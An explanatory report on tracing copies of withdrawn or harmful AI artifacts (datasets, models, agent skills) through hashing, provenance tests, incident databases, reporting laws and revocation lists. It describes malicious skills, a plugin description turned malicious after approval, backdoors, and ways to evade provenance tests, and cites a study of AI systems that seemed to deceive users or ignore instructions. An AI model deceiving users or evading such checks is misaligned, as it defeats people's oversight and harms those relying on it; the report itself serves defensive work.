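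Re-uploads of this model are popular. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of downloads from Hugging Face, ranks models created between August 2024 and August 2025. One called "stable-diffusion-v1-5" had 2.4% of the downloads, second only to DeepSeek-R1, and another with "archive" in its name had 1.1%. Runway's original dates from 2022, so both must be later uploads.

Hashing a file in pieces makes the test less fragile. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes storage systems that hash each block of weights separately. If someone retrains only a few layers of a model, the other blocks still match. Block hashing alone would not help with the half-precision file, because rounding changes nearly every weight. But an investigator who has the original could convert it in the same way and compare the blocks, ignoring the added description.

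Exact matching misses most copying of agent skills. Only 14.6% of the skills that Zhu and colleagues examined were exact duplicates of another skill. Hashing found about a quarter of the redundant entries that their similarity search found.

### Similar pictures, text and code

A perceptual hash describes how a picture looks. A simple version shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and records whether each square is brighter than the average, which gives 64 bits. Resizing the picture changes few of these bits. Brightening it also changes few, because the average rises along with the squares.

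To compare two pictures, a program counts the bits that differ and reports a match if there are, say, ten or fewer. If the bits of unrelated pictures were like coin tosses, about 32 would differ, and a false match would occur about once in 100 million comparisons. But many real pictures share patterns, such as a bright sky above dark ground, so false matches are more common.

The program needs the pictures or their perceptual hashes. A simple perceptual hash would still match a resized picture, which LAION's cryptographic hashes would have missed. Cropping, rotating or mirroring a picture can prevent a match, as can small changes designed to do so.

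Programs that compare text often count the words two documents share, giving rare words more weight. Zhu and colleagues do this for a skill as a whole and separately for its description, instructions and code, then combine the scores. In a test on 150 pairs of copies and 150 unrelated pairs, the method found 139 of the copies and wrongly matched seven unrelated pairs. It caught all 93 copies that were exact, renamed or partly edited, but only 46 of the 57 that were thoroughly rewritten. A common method that compares short runs of characters found about 11 of those 57. Half of the copies came from automatic alterations, so people who disguise a skill carefully may evade detection more often.

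The method needs the full text of each skill but ignores any attached files. In one copied skill, the new author moved all 26 blocks of code out of the main file and added links to 24 smaller skills. Comparing only the code would have found nothing in common, even though the copy still named the original author.

Most methods that compare words fail on translated copies. In the react-codeshift case, the Japanese version of the faulty skill would have shared few words with the English one. A search for only the invented package name finds the Japanese version, as well as the copy that used a different package runner (a tool that fetches a package and runs it in one step). The search Eriksen recommends to developers also includes the original runner's name, so it would miss the copy with the different runner.

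The best way to find copies is to search for the smallest piece of text that the harm depends on. This search also finds harmless pages, such as warnings about the incident. It misses translated copies if the harmful instruction is in ordinary words, because a translator will change all of them.

For Python packages, Park and colleagues compare source files. An unchanged file counts as one, an edited file as a half, and an added or deleted file as zero. They divide the sum by the number of files and treat a package that scores 0.5 or more as a copy. If someone changes one line in each of a package's ten files, the score is exactly 0.5. Also adding one new file lowers the score to 5/11, or about 0.45, and the method misses the copy.

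Park and colleagues checked their method on 3,086 pairs of packages. Of the pairs it flagged, 92% were real copies, and it found 77% of the copies among the 3,086 pairs. The share it finds of all copies is probably lower, because they checked only pairs that the method had scored above 0.1, which left out copies that had changed too much to reach that score.

### Comparing models' weights

Each layer of a language model contains many small calculating units, which start training with random weights. Unless two models are related, the fifth unit in one is therefore no more likely to resemble the fifth unit in the other than to resemble any other unit. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If most units match the unit in the same position, the models probably share an origin. If the models are independent, the matches look like a random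 shuffle, and the researchers can calculate exactly how likely a given result is to arise by chance.

One study compared 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2, which made 210 pairs. Its test correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had trained on 750 billion more tokens than its parent, so even very long fine-tuning did not hide the connection.

The test requires the weights of both models, so an outsider can't use it on a model that a company runs on its own servers. Someone can defeat the basic version by reordering the units, which doesn't change what the model does. A second version first matches the units by comparing their responses to the same input. It still works if someone reorders the units, changes the model's size, or retrains individual layers from scratch. It showed which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had become layers of the smaller Llama 3.2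 3B. It does not give an exact probability, but its scores for 141 independent pairs were close to what chance would produce.

### Comparing models' answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model was derived from another. The tester only needs to be able to send prompts to the models. They give the suspected copy and its supposed parent the same short random texts and count how often both continue with the same token. They also compare the suspected copy with unrelated models, called controls. Suppose the suspected copy agrees with its supposed parent on 60% of prompts and with no control on more than 40%. With enough prompts, that gap is too large to be chance, and the test reports a relationship.

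Across two collections totalling more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real. None of the models had more than about 4 billion weights.

Two medical models trained on similar data may agree often enough to look related when they aren't, especially if all the controls are general-purpose models. A control from the same parent as the suspect also agrees with it often, which can hide the relationship. Heavy fine-tuning or deliberate changes to a model's answers can hide it too.

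Other researchers have got very different results with this test. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried it on 160 related pairs and 2,400 unrelated ones. The test found 146 of the related pairs and wrongly flagged one unrelated pair. When Zhang and colleagues set it to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs, it found only 19 of 98 related ones.

Much of the difference probably comes from prompt format. In Zhang's main experiment, the original model often received plain text while the suspect received the same text in a chat format, which can change the next word a model predicts. When every model received plain text, the 2025 test distinguished related pairs from unrelated ones very well, and did slightly better overall than Stemma, the researchers' own method.

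Stemma identifies copies of a model by the mistakes they share with it on multiple-choice questions. It selects 40 questions to which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model usually does not give. In the main experiment, it found 86 of the 98 pairs of related models, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

Stemma needs the original model's internal scores for each answer but only ordinary text from the suspected copy, so it suits a developer looking for copies of its own model on other companies' services. The suspected copy's owner could defeat it by finding out which questions it uses and changing the copy's answers to them. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a Stemma score as the sole basis for enforcement.

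### Which model came first

A high similarity score does not show which of two models is the parent. To find out, Li, Zeng and colleagues compare both with a third model from the same family. If the parent is at (0, 0) on a map and two fine-tuned children are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the directions from the parent to the children are 90° apart, while the directions from either child to the other two models are only 45° apart. Whichever of the two models has the wider angle between the directions to the other two is therefore likely to be the parent.

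Real models have billions of weights instead of two map coordinates, but separate fine-tuning runs still tend to move them in very different directions. The method picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions on 176 language models from 16 families. Its accuracy fell to 82.4% when it had to decide whether two models were parent and child or two children of the same parent. It needs the weights of all three models, and it can fail if the children have changed in similar ways.

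Li, Zeng and colleagues took the correct answers from the models' pages on Hugging Face, and such pages are often incomplete or wrong. Lan and colleagues examined all 2,751,212 model repositories there in March 2026 and found that only 25.8% named a base model or family. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% named neither. Users also copy these labels from other repositories or edit them incorrectly.

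The archive page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face lists version 1.4 as its base model. According to a copy of the original documentation, also on Hugging Face, both versions came from version 1.2, so 1.4 is a sibling. If researchers found a problem that first arose in version 1.4, anyone who relied on the archive's label would wrongly suspect version 1.5 as well.

Missing labels can mislead people too. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) uses the term "lineage mirages" for false patterns that appear when researchers study only labelled models. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, researchers hired people to fill in missing details, including parent models, for 2,875 of the most downloaded models. Doing the same for the whole hub would be very expensive.

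### Searching 2.5 million models

Suppose a hub holds 2.5 million models, and 50 of them are copies of a withdrawn model. A very good test finds 99% of copies and wrongly flags only 0.1% of other models. It would flag about 50 real copies and about 2,500 other models, so only about 2% of the flagged models would be copies.

| Search | Copies flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
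| One test on every model | 50 | 2,500 | 2% |
| Two independent tests, both positive | 49 | 2 or 3 | 95% |
| Two tests that share a tenth of their false alarms | 49 | 250 | 16% |
| One test on 5,000 likely candidates that include every copy | 50 | 5 | 91% |

A second test with the same error rates would wrongly flag only 0.1% of the 2,500 false alarms, or two or three, if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. But even a small overlap in their mistakes removes most of the benefit.

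Two tests of a model's origin are likely to produce the same false positives. If an attacker fine-tuned a popular model to do something harmful, thousands of harmless models may have the same parent, and both tests could flag all of them. A better second test is to check for the harm itself, for example whether a flagged model produces the abusive pictures that led to the withdrawal. This is much harder if the harm is a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

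In the trial by Li, Zeng and colleagues, 146 of the 147 pairs that the 2025 test flagged were truly related, but one in 16 of all the pairs tested was related, a far higher share than in the imaginary hub. At the same error rates, a search of the hub would produce about 46 real copies and 1,000 false alarms. The number of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 5,800, because the estimate relies on a single false alarm in 2,400 comparisons. Stemma, set to 1% false alarms, would wrongly flag about 25,000 models.

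Narrowing the search first also saves time. Stemma takes about 38 seconds to check one suspected copy, so checking 2.5 million models one after another would take about three years. A host could start with models of the same design and size as the withdrawn one. It should not rely on names, because uploaders can disguise them, as they did with Civitai's deleted models.

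## What incident records and reporting rules say after disclosure

Before a host can search for copies of a harmful artifact, someone has to tell it that the artifact is harmful and describe the artifact precisely. Public incident databases are an obvious place to look for this information. The AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), which editors compile by hand, cover AI of every kind. The newest database is the Agent Incident Registry, whose first 487 records all concern AI agents (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026).

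| Database | What one entry represents | How later reports join it | Where a response would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An incident, with links to public reports | Anyone can submit another report | An optional statement from the party allegedly responsible |
| OECD monitor | A cluster of news articles about one event | Software adds articles for four days | The summary, if the first articles mention one |
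| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy | Editors link to sources | A field for responses |
| Agent Incident Registry | An event, campaign, joint advisory or vulnerability | Curators merge duplicates by hand | A field for remediation |

The fields described for these databases do not include an incident's current status, a list of surviving copies, or a date for the next check.

### Entry 1349

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1349* covers NudeNet, a dataset of nude pictures found to include images of child sexual abuse. The entry attributes the finding to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and notes that researchers had widely downloaded and cited the dataset. Its description ends with the sentence "The dataset was subsequently removed following notification."

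From this, a reader can infer that somebody notified a host and that the host took something down. The entry does not name the site or say when the removal happened. The Canadian Centre's account was narrower, since it covered only the images the Centre had identified. Of the seven possible meanings of "resolved", the entry supports the weakest, that the listing is gone, and perhaps the second weakest.

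A careful reader might guess that copies remain, because so many people had downloaded the dataset. The entry also lists image classifiers and content detection models among the systems involved, but it doesn't identify them or show whether anyone has replaced them. A company that uses a NudeNet classifier would learn only that it may have a problem.

The entry dates the incident to October 24, 2025, around the time of the Canadian Centre's announcement, but the dataset had been public for years by then. If such a company relied on that date and checked only later downloads, it would miss all the earlier ones.

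The entry contains one news report, by 404 Media. It does not include 404 Media's other article, about the app developer who lost access to his Google accounts after storing the dataset there, though anyone could submit it. The database also suggests three similar incidents, which software picks by comparing texts. These concern exam monitoring, violent image captions and offensive advertisements, and do not include LAION-5B, the case most like NudeNet.

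One of two database features that could record what happened later is the "variant", a further incident with the same causes, harms and AI system as a known one. People can add variants that no news outlet has covered. A re-upload of NudeNet would plausibly qualify. Entry 1349 shows no variants, but this is weak evidence that no re-uploads exist, because someone would have had to find and submit one.

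The other feature is the official response, which the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* describes as a public statement from whoever allegedly developed or deployed the system. It should explain what happened, why, and what the organisation "has done or is going to do" about it, so a promise of future action is enough. For example, after Knightscope's security robot hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre in 2016, the company described its apology and how it had made amends to the family, but the database's editors note that it gave few details about preventing another collision. Entry 1349 shows no official response.

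### Four days of news

The OECD's monitor is largely automated. According to the OECD, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models classify the event as an incident, a hazard or neither. When the event enters the database, a model writes the title and summary from three leading articles. The software adds further articles for four days. The OECD warns that anything published later is "likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

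A four-day window covers the peak of media attention and limits the risk of merging unrelated events in a database that gains between 10 and 30 entries a day. But it suits a single event, such as a crash, better than a harmful file that can keep spreading after disclosure. The OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Skills Turn OpenClaw Into Malware Delivery Platform* (2026) covers the first large wave of malicious skills on ClawHub. Its summary, dated February 7, mentions hundreds of malicious skills and ends with the new automated scans introduced in response.

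Under the four-day rule, that entry would have stopped growing around February 11. Koi raised its count of malicious skills a few days later, and in May Unit 42 was still finding some that the scans had not blocked. Those findings may have their own entries, as the Reuters tests of Grok do, but a reader who opens only the February entry will see the problem and an apparent solution.

The OECD also plans to let people submit incidents directly. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 pieces of information that such a report could contain. Seven are mandatory, including a description, the severity and the type of harm. An optional question covers actions taken, with "ceasing" and "remediation" among the choices. The form includes the date the incident first occurred, but not the date it ended.

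Perset and colleagues drew partly on the OECD's portal for product recalls, which covers 47 jurisdictions. A recall is the closest consumer equivalent to a revocation, because it is a request that people stop using something they already have. None of the 29 items covers whether anyone has told the holders of an artifact to stop using it.

One optional item, the steps needed to reproduce the incident, could still help with a later check. Those steps would let an outsider retest a hosted chatbot a year later, much as the Reuters reporters did. They would help less with a withdrawn dataset, because the tester would first have to find the copies.

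### One record per campaign

The Agent Incident Registry is closer to a scientific catalogue. Its curators collected 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates to reach 487 records. Each record has at least one source that the curators fetched, a sentence quoted from that source, and a permanent number. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares these numbers to CVE, the standard numbering system for software vulnerabilities.

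The registry separates harm to real people or organisations from harm that researchers only demonstrated. Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve real harm. Kumar and colleagues caution that this percentage depends on who publishes. Vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations make up 285 of the records but include only five of the cases of real harm, so if security researchers published more of them, the percentage would fall and agents would look safer.

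Under the counting rule, a campaign gets one record regardless of how many artifacts, downloads or victims it involves. ClawHavoc would count once whether it had three skills or hundreds, and a re-upload of one of them would normally leave the count unchanged. This sensibly avoids counting the same event many times, but the number of records cannot be used to measure how far a harmful file has spread.

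The registry has a remediation field that could describe a cleanup, but Kumar and colleagues do not report how many records have an entry there. Curators who rely on public sources may often lack the information to fill it in, since the sources for 390 of the 487 records (80%) did not reveal whether the system's safeguards had worked.

The curators plan a correction process independent of their employer, which sells security products for agents. The process was not yet running when they froze the data in September 2026.

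### What news coverage leaves out

All of these databases depend heavily on what companies, researchers and journalists make public. The taxonomy that Popchanovska and colleagues built from 9,705 news articles gives the broadest picture of the responses that reach the public. They began with an existing list of precautions in four categories: governance, technical security, day-to-day operations and transparency. They then added four more categories for responses in the articles that did not fit.

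| Added category | Examples | Share of classified entries, by database |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive actions | Disabling a feature, withdrawing a model | 20–25% |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | Lawsuits, investigations, fines | 34–45% |
| Financial, economic and market controls | Compensation, removal from an app store | 13–16% |
| Avoidance and denial | Refusing to act, rejecting responsibility | 3–4% |

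Removing a dataset would probably count as a corrective action. None of the taxonomy's 32 subcategories specifically covers telling people who hold copies to stop using them, or checking that a removal worked, although broader ones such as risk disclosure and auditing could include both.

The percentages describe what journalists report. Journalists cover lawsuits and fines but rarely write about a company's silence, so avoidance is probably more common than the reported 3–4%.

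The study used only one article per entry, so it also captures each incident at a single moment. For the AI Incident Database, that article was the first report linked to the incident. A language model found no response in 2,803 of the 9,705 articles, including 35% of the articles from the OECD's monitor. Some of these articles did not describe an AI incident, and others may have appeared before anyone had responded.

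A single article can miss later developments in an incident, as Italy's 2023 dispute with OpenAI shows. The article from the AI Incident Database covered the Italian data protection authority's order and OpenAI's decision to block ChatGPT in the country. Popchanovska and colleagues needed an entry in the OECD's monitor to learn that the service returned that spring while the investigation continued. The news site CNET told staff in January of that year that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again. A database that had saved only a January article would record the practice as ended and omit the reported plan to resume it.

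Turning articles into data can also make a response look more certain than it was. In a sample of 100 articles, a second language model compared 375 extracted statements with the originals and judged 87% of them faithful. Most of the others had lost the article's hedging or attribution, which can turn "the company said it had removed the file" into "the company removed the file".

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, criticise news-based databases for favouring stories that are novel, emotional or deadly, and because adding an incident can take months. They instead searched more than 183,000 AI conversations that users had shared on X and found 698 incidents in which an AI system seemed to deceive people, ignore their instructions or behave in related ways. Their method can't find a forgotten dataset, because a file on a disk produces no conversation to share.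 Reporters are also unlikely to find one unless they look for it, as The Transmitter did with the photographs of autistic children.

### Security advisories

Security advisories are more useful to anyone checking whether a particular machine is affected. CVE gives each publicly known vulnerability a permanent number so people know they are discussing the same flaw. OSV is a public database that collects advisories from many sources in one format. Its entries identify the registry, the package and the affected versions in a form a program can read.

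OSV also lists malicious packages, most of which have no CVE number because they are deliberate attacks rather than flaws in a legitimate product. In May 2026, Twinkle, an AI agent that wrote a guest post for the security researcher Matt Suiche's website, counted 219,201 OSV entries for npm and 20,072 for PyPI. From a search for words such as "malicious" and "backdoor", it estimated that about 97% of the npm entries and 57% of the PyPI entries were about malicious packages. These percentages are rough because an ordinary advisory can contain the same words.

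Suppose OSV lists version 5.3.1 of a package as malicious. A company that keeps an inventory of the software on its machines can find every recorded installation of that version within seconds. It can do this without npm's help, even if npm deleted the package months ago. A news summary in an incident database rarely contains the exact names and versions needed for such a search.

However, the list has to be complete. Companies that relied on the shorter published list during the ChainDrop attack could have missed infected versions. Kumar and colleagues also cite an audit which found that inconsistent entries in the main US vulnerability database were enough to change the conclusions of studies that used them.

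A supplier uses a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement to report whether its product is "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation" with respect to a known vulnerability. For example, if an AI assistant includes a flawed package but never runs the flawed part, its supplier can declare it "not affected" and spare customers an unnecessary repair.

VEX therefore has the status field that the incident databases lack, and a supplier can change the status as it learns more. But the statement is the supplier's own claim, and "fixed" applies to a version of the product, so a customer who hasn't installed that version still has the flaw.

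This system misses many copies of skills and datasets because advisories identify software by name and version. A skill copied from a stranger's repository may have neither a registry name nor a version number. A dataset on a university disk has no installer to check it against advisories. Park and colleagues found that even ordinary packages are usually missed once people rename them.

For some harms, an advisory also has nothing to list. For example, no package called react-codeshift existed until Eriksen registered the invented name. Abuse images in a dataset are not a vulnerability in the usual sense either, because no software update would repair the harm.

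### Duties to report

Incident databases and advisories mostly depend on people choosing to publish. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), prepared for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, suggests a mandatory repository, under federal oversight, for validated reports from those directly involved. It also proposes linking incident reports to government registers of AI systems, which typically list each system's purpose, inputs, outputs and responsible parties. These registers would help investigators trace a withdrawn dataset only if they also named the datasets used for each system.

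Legislators have already created narrower duties, and technology companies have proposed a voluntary scheme called SAFE, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

| Rule | What must be reported | First report | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Within 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider investigates and takes corrective action |
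| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | Within 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The developer may amend its report |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident involving a large developer's frontier model | Within 72 hours | No fixed date for a later report |
| SAFE (proposed) | Unauthorised access to another party's systems, a breach of confidential information, and some near misses | Within four business days, in confidence | A public report within 30 days where appropriate; an update on remediation within 90 days |

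SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then.

None of the three laws requires a company to prove that the harm has ended. Article 73 comes closest, because the provider must assess the risk and correct it, and the authorities can also take measures. Under SB 53, the report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer could meet that requirement on the day it discovered the incident.

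The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires stricter follow-up. Signatories must update the authorities at least every four weeks until a serious incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days. How long the updates continue therefore depends on what the developer means by "resolved". If the developer counts a takedown as resolving the incident, the updates could stop while copies of the model are still in use.

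These rules would also miss most incidents that involve shared files. "High-risk" in the AI Act refers to uses such as screening job applicants or ranking emergency calls, and "frontier" in the two state laws refers to models that take a very large amount of computation to train. NudeNet, a dataset, and the malicious skills on skills.sh, which were folders of instructions, fit neither category. If someone poisoned an open model and a company used it to rank emergency calls, a resulting death could trigger Article 73. But the company would report only on its own system, and other companies that had downloaded the same model would not automatically be told.

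*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats what happens after a report as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system, along with others such as who reports and whether reporting is mandatory. The laws are much more specific about the first deadline than about anything that follows it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think even that deadline is too slow, because people responding to an emergency may need information within hours or minutes.

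SAFE would also require its members to preserve evidence, including prompts and records of the tools an agent used. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep similar material and give it to investigators on request. Such records could identify the exact skill or plugin behind an incident, which anyone else with the same file needs to know.

SAFE's 90-day update also has the advantage of making a company return to an incident after the news coverage has ended. If the Eclipse Foundation had owed an update on GlassWorm 90 days after declaring the incident closed, it would have been due on January 19, 2026. By then, researchers had reported two more batches of infected extensions.

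## What lasting incident tracking would require

A 90-day update like SAFE's sets a date for revisiting an incident, but somebody still has to decide what to check then and who may close the case. Medical device regulators, accident investigators and scholarly publishers have dealt with both problems for decades, and parts of their solutions suit shared files.

### How other fields close a case

In the United States, removing a dangerous medical device and closing the case are separate steps. The manufacturer first notifies the people and hospitals that have the device, then takes it back or repairs it. It may also run effectiveness checks, contacting recipients to find out whether they got the notice and acted on it. FindLaw's *Recall strategy* lists five levels of checking, from contacting every recipient to contacting none.

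The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees recalls, usually asks the manufacturer for a progress report every two to four weeks. Under the rules in eCFR's *Recall status reports*, each report should include the number of recipients who did not respond. A skill registry with anonymous installation counts could not provide that number.

The FDA marks a recall "completed" when the manufacturer believes it has finished. FindLaw's *Termination of a recall* explains that the recall is "terminated" only when the FDA itself decides that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts and that it is "reasonable to assume" the devices are gone or repaired. The FDA doesn't need proof that nobody still has an unrepaired device.

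GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by auditors for the US Congress, describes a case that needed a stronger response two years after it began. In 2022, the maker of a silicone breathing tube gave customers new advice on what to do if the tube blocked a patient's airway. In July 2024, after 77 complaints, some about brain injuries and deaths, the maker told customers to stop using the tube. The recall was still open a year later.

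The FDA often fails to carry out the last steps of a recall. Of the 3,934 device recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 62% were still ongoing when GAO examined them, though most of those were recent. The FDA aims to terminate a recall within three months of its completion, but it missed that target 74% of the time. Officials said that termination was on the "back burner" because they had too few staff, and that staff also often skipped reading progress reports and visiting recipients. Trade groups told GAO that leaving a recall open may also lead patients to avoid a device after the manufacturer has fixed the problem.

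A case can also close without success. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US transport accidents and recommends changes to whoever could prevent similar ones. NTSB's *Status Explanation* sets out how it grades the results. A recipient that has only promised to act gets "Open—Acceptable Response", whereas the AI Incident Database accepts a promise as an official response. If the recipient refuses and more discussion would be pointless, the board can mark the recommendation "Closed—Unacceptable Action", which ends its work on the recommendation without suggesting that the danger has passed.

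The NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable in 2025, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. It also reclassifies old recommendations when a new accident gives it reason to. In its report on the 2009 Colgan Air crash, it downgraded recommendations it had made as early as 2003, according to *Previously Issued Recommendations Reclassified in This Report*.

Discredited papers are more like withdrawn datasets, because copies remain in databases and on readers' computers. Scholarly publishers' standard for handling them is NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024). A retraction warns readers not to rely on a paper. Removal, which is rare, takes away the full text but keeps the title, authors and other descriptive data. An editor who suspects a problem can publish an "expression of concern" before reaching a decision.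 NISO expects other sites that distribute the paper to show its status wherever people read, download or cite it.

A label like this can spread to other services. Luccioni and colleagues found that a directory of research datasets had marked MS-Celeb-1M, a withdrawn collection of face photographs, as deprecated, and that Google's dataset search displayed the same warning. Researchers used the data in hundreds of papers anyway. They treat retracted papers similarly. *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* (Bakker, 2025) reports that only about 5% of citations to such papers mention the retraction. The NISO standard was only a year old at the time, so this figure is poor evidence of whether it works.

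A manufacturer that recalls a medical device usually has a list of its customers, and a device that a hospital has sent back is no longer in use there. Copied files have no such list, and someone who deletes a dataset may have another copy on a different disk. Whoever wrote a malicious skill will not run a recall. A tracker of AI incidents could still let someone other than the host decide when a case closes, report how many holders nobody has reached, and keep a public page after the file is gone.

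### A record for a copied file

An incident's page needs a permanent identifier, fingerprints of the harmful files, their lineage, and a dated status with evidence for every channel. It should also list an owner, the date of the next check, and the conditions for closing and reopening the case.

Each distribution channel needs its own status, as the ClawHub case shows. In early 2026, OpenClaw removed malicious skills from the registry but left them in its public code repository, which many people were copying. *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* reports that the OpenSourceMalware team had raised this with OpenClaw several times. A single "removed" status, though accurate for the registry, would have misled anyone who used the repository.

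A file that was public only briefly is also worth recording. Kamil Mankowski of CERT.at knows of Python packages that PyPI quarantined so quickly that some good security companies never noticed them. If those companies' customers had installed one, they might never find out.

The table shows such a record for the July 2026 skills.sh campaign. The conditions for closing and reopening are suggestions, and the rest comes from Zenity Labs and OSV's advisory *MAL-2026-10484* (2026).

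| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Two OSV numbers for the Python packages; Zenity Labs gives none for the skills |
| Fingerprints | Hashes of 12 malicious files, including three versions of the setup document, and of the altered skills |
| Lineage | Copied from legitimate projects; derivatives unknown |
| Harmful from | July 6 for the program code in the attacker's repository; July 11 for the skills; July 13 and 20 for the packages |
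| Victims | Unknown |
| Owner | Nobody named |
| Next check | None announced |
| Close when | Two searches a month apart find no public copy, the attacker's server is offline, and users have received a warning through their agents |
| Reopen if | A listed hash or the attacker's web address turns up in another file, or a new victim comes forward |

| Channel | Status | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
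| Listings on skills.sh | Removed | August 2 |
| The attacker's GitHub repositories | Removed | August 2 |
| The two packages on PyPI | No downloads after July 26; unknown whether the files still have working addresses | July 26 |
| Package mirrors | Unknown | None |
| Other repositories and skill directories | Unknown | A warning that copies may remain |
| Users' machines | Unknown | A total of 1.7 million installations, which does not show how many machines have the skills |
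| The attacker's server | Unknown | Last observed on July 21 |

Most of the unknowns concern places that GitHub and the skills.sh directory don't control. Someone who ran the attacker's copy of Paperclip on July 8 was at risk before any of the skills became harmful, so a single start date for the whole campaign would have missed that person.

An incident owner might have shortened the campaign. On July 13, OSV published the web address to which the first package sent stolen passwords. The attacker had put an address on the same domain in the skills' setup document two days earlier. Anyone who had searched public repositories for that domain on July 13 might have found the skills 19 days before Zenity Labs did. OSV's advisory was last modified about two hours after publication and does not mention the skills. It warns that the attacker quickly tested the stolen credentials, so victims needed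 to change them at once.

### Revocation that reaches holders

A public record helps only people who look at it, but a registry can reach others by publishing a status that installers read. PyPI already has a "quarantined" marker, but installers that download a file directly from the address in a lock file don't read it. They could check the package's status with the registry first, though this would slow installation somewhat. Until they do, CERT.at advises developers to make sure their security scans cover lock files.

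Agents could run a similar check each time they load a skill or plugin. In one experiment in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a plugin's description became malicious after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the plugin's name, and in none of 16 when it applied to a hash of the description that the software checked at every call.

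This would have protected people who installed clean versions of the skills.sh campaign's skills, because any later change would have needed a new approval. It would not have helped anyone who first installed the skills after July 11, who would have approved the malicious version. To protect them, the agent also needs a list of known harmful files.

A trusted organisation could publish such a revocation list and sign it with a secret key. Each entry would contain a file's hash, the reason for the revocation, and advice on cleaning up. The agent would use the matching public key to confirm that nobody had altered the list, so even an untrusted mirror could distribute it. A hostile mirror could still serve last month's list. To prevent this, every list needs a version number and an expiry date, and the agent should reject any list that has expired or is older than the one it already has.

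The agent's developer then has to decide what happens when no current list is available. If the agent refuses to load any skill, an attacker can disable thousands of agents by taking the list offline. If it loads everything, an attacker who blocks the list can keep a revoked skill running. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to refuse skills that can read passwords or send data, and load the others with a warning.

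Revocations can also be wrong. In May 2026 a security advisory warned that any computer with a certain npm package "should be considered fully compromised", but the detection was a false positive. The withdrawn notice, OSV's *MAL-2026-3654* (2026), is still online so that links to it keep working. A revocation list needs the same ability to withdraw an entry. Requiring two organisations to sign each revocation would also be safer, because whoever controls the list can switch off other people's software.

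In an example with invented numbers, 10,000 machines have a revoked skill, 70% of them run an agent that checks the revocation list, and 90% of those go online within a week. After that week, the revocation has reached 6,300 machines and missed 3,700. It also misses copies of the skill that differ by even one character, unless the list includes something else the copies share, such as the attacker's web address.

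The list has no effect on offline copies until somebody connects the machine, and a host that wants to distribute a harmful file will ignore the list. Datasets and models are harder to revoke than skills because people often load them with their own scripts. A popular library could check a dataset's hash when it downloads or opens the files, but a script that reads pictures from a folder would not run that check.

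### Estimating the copies nobody has found

A tracker can estimate how many public copies it has missed by comparing two searches. Suppose one team finds 40 copies of a withdrawn model, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. Together the teams have found 46 copies (40 + 30 − 24).

The second team found 24 of the first team's 40 copies, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the copies that exist, then its 30 copies are 60% of the total:

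estimated total = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

About four copies are therefore still missing. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from 46 to about 55.

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a copy found by the first team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice it usually is more likely, because both teams easily find clearly named copies on popular sites and miss disguised ones. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

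For example, suppose 50 copies are obvious and 50 are disguised. Each team has an 80% chance of finding a given obvious copy and a 10% chance of finding a given disguised one. On average, each team finds 40 + 5 = 45 copies, and the two lists share 32 obvious copies and 0.5 disguised ones. The estimate is 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62, so it misses about 38 of the 100 copies.

If one team searches mainly model hubs and the other mainly code repositories, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. If the same searches had only two copies in common, the estimated total would be 600.

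Kumar and colleagues also found many incidents more than once when they compiled the Agent Incident Registry. They warn that these duplicates cannot be used to estimate how many incidents were never disclosed or found, because the registry's sources overlap and were not a random sample.

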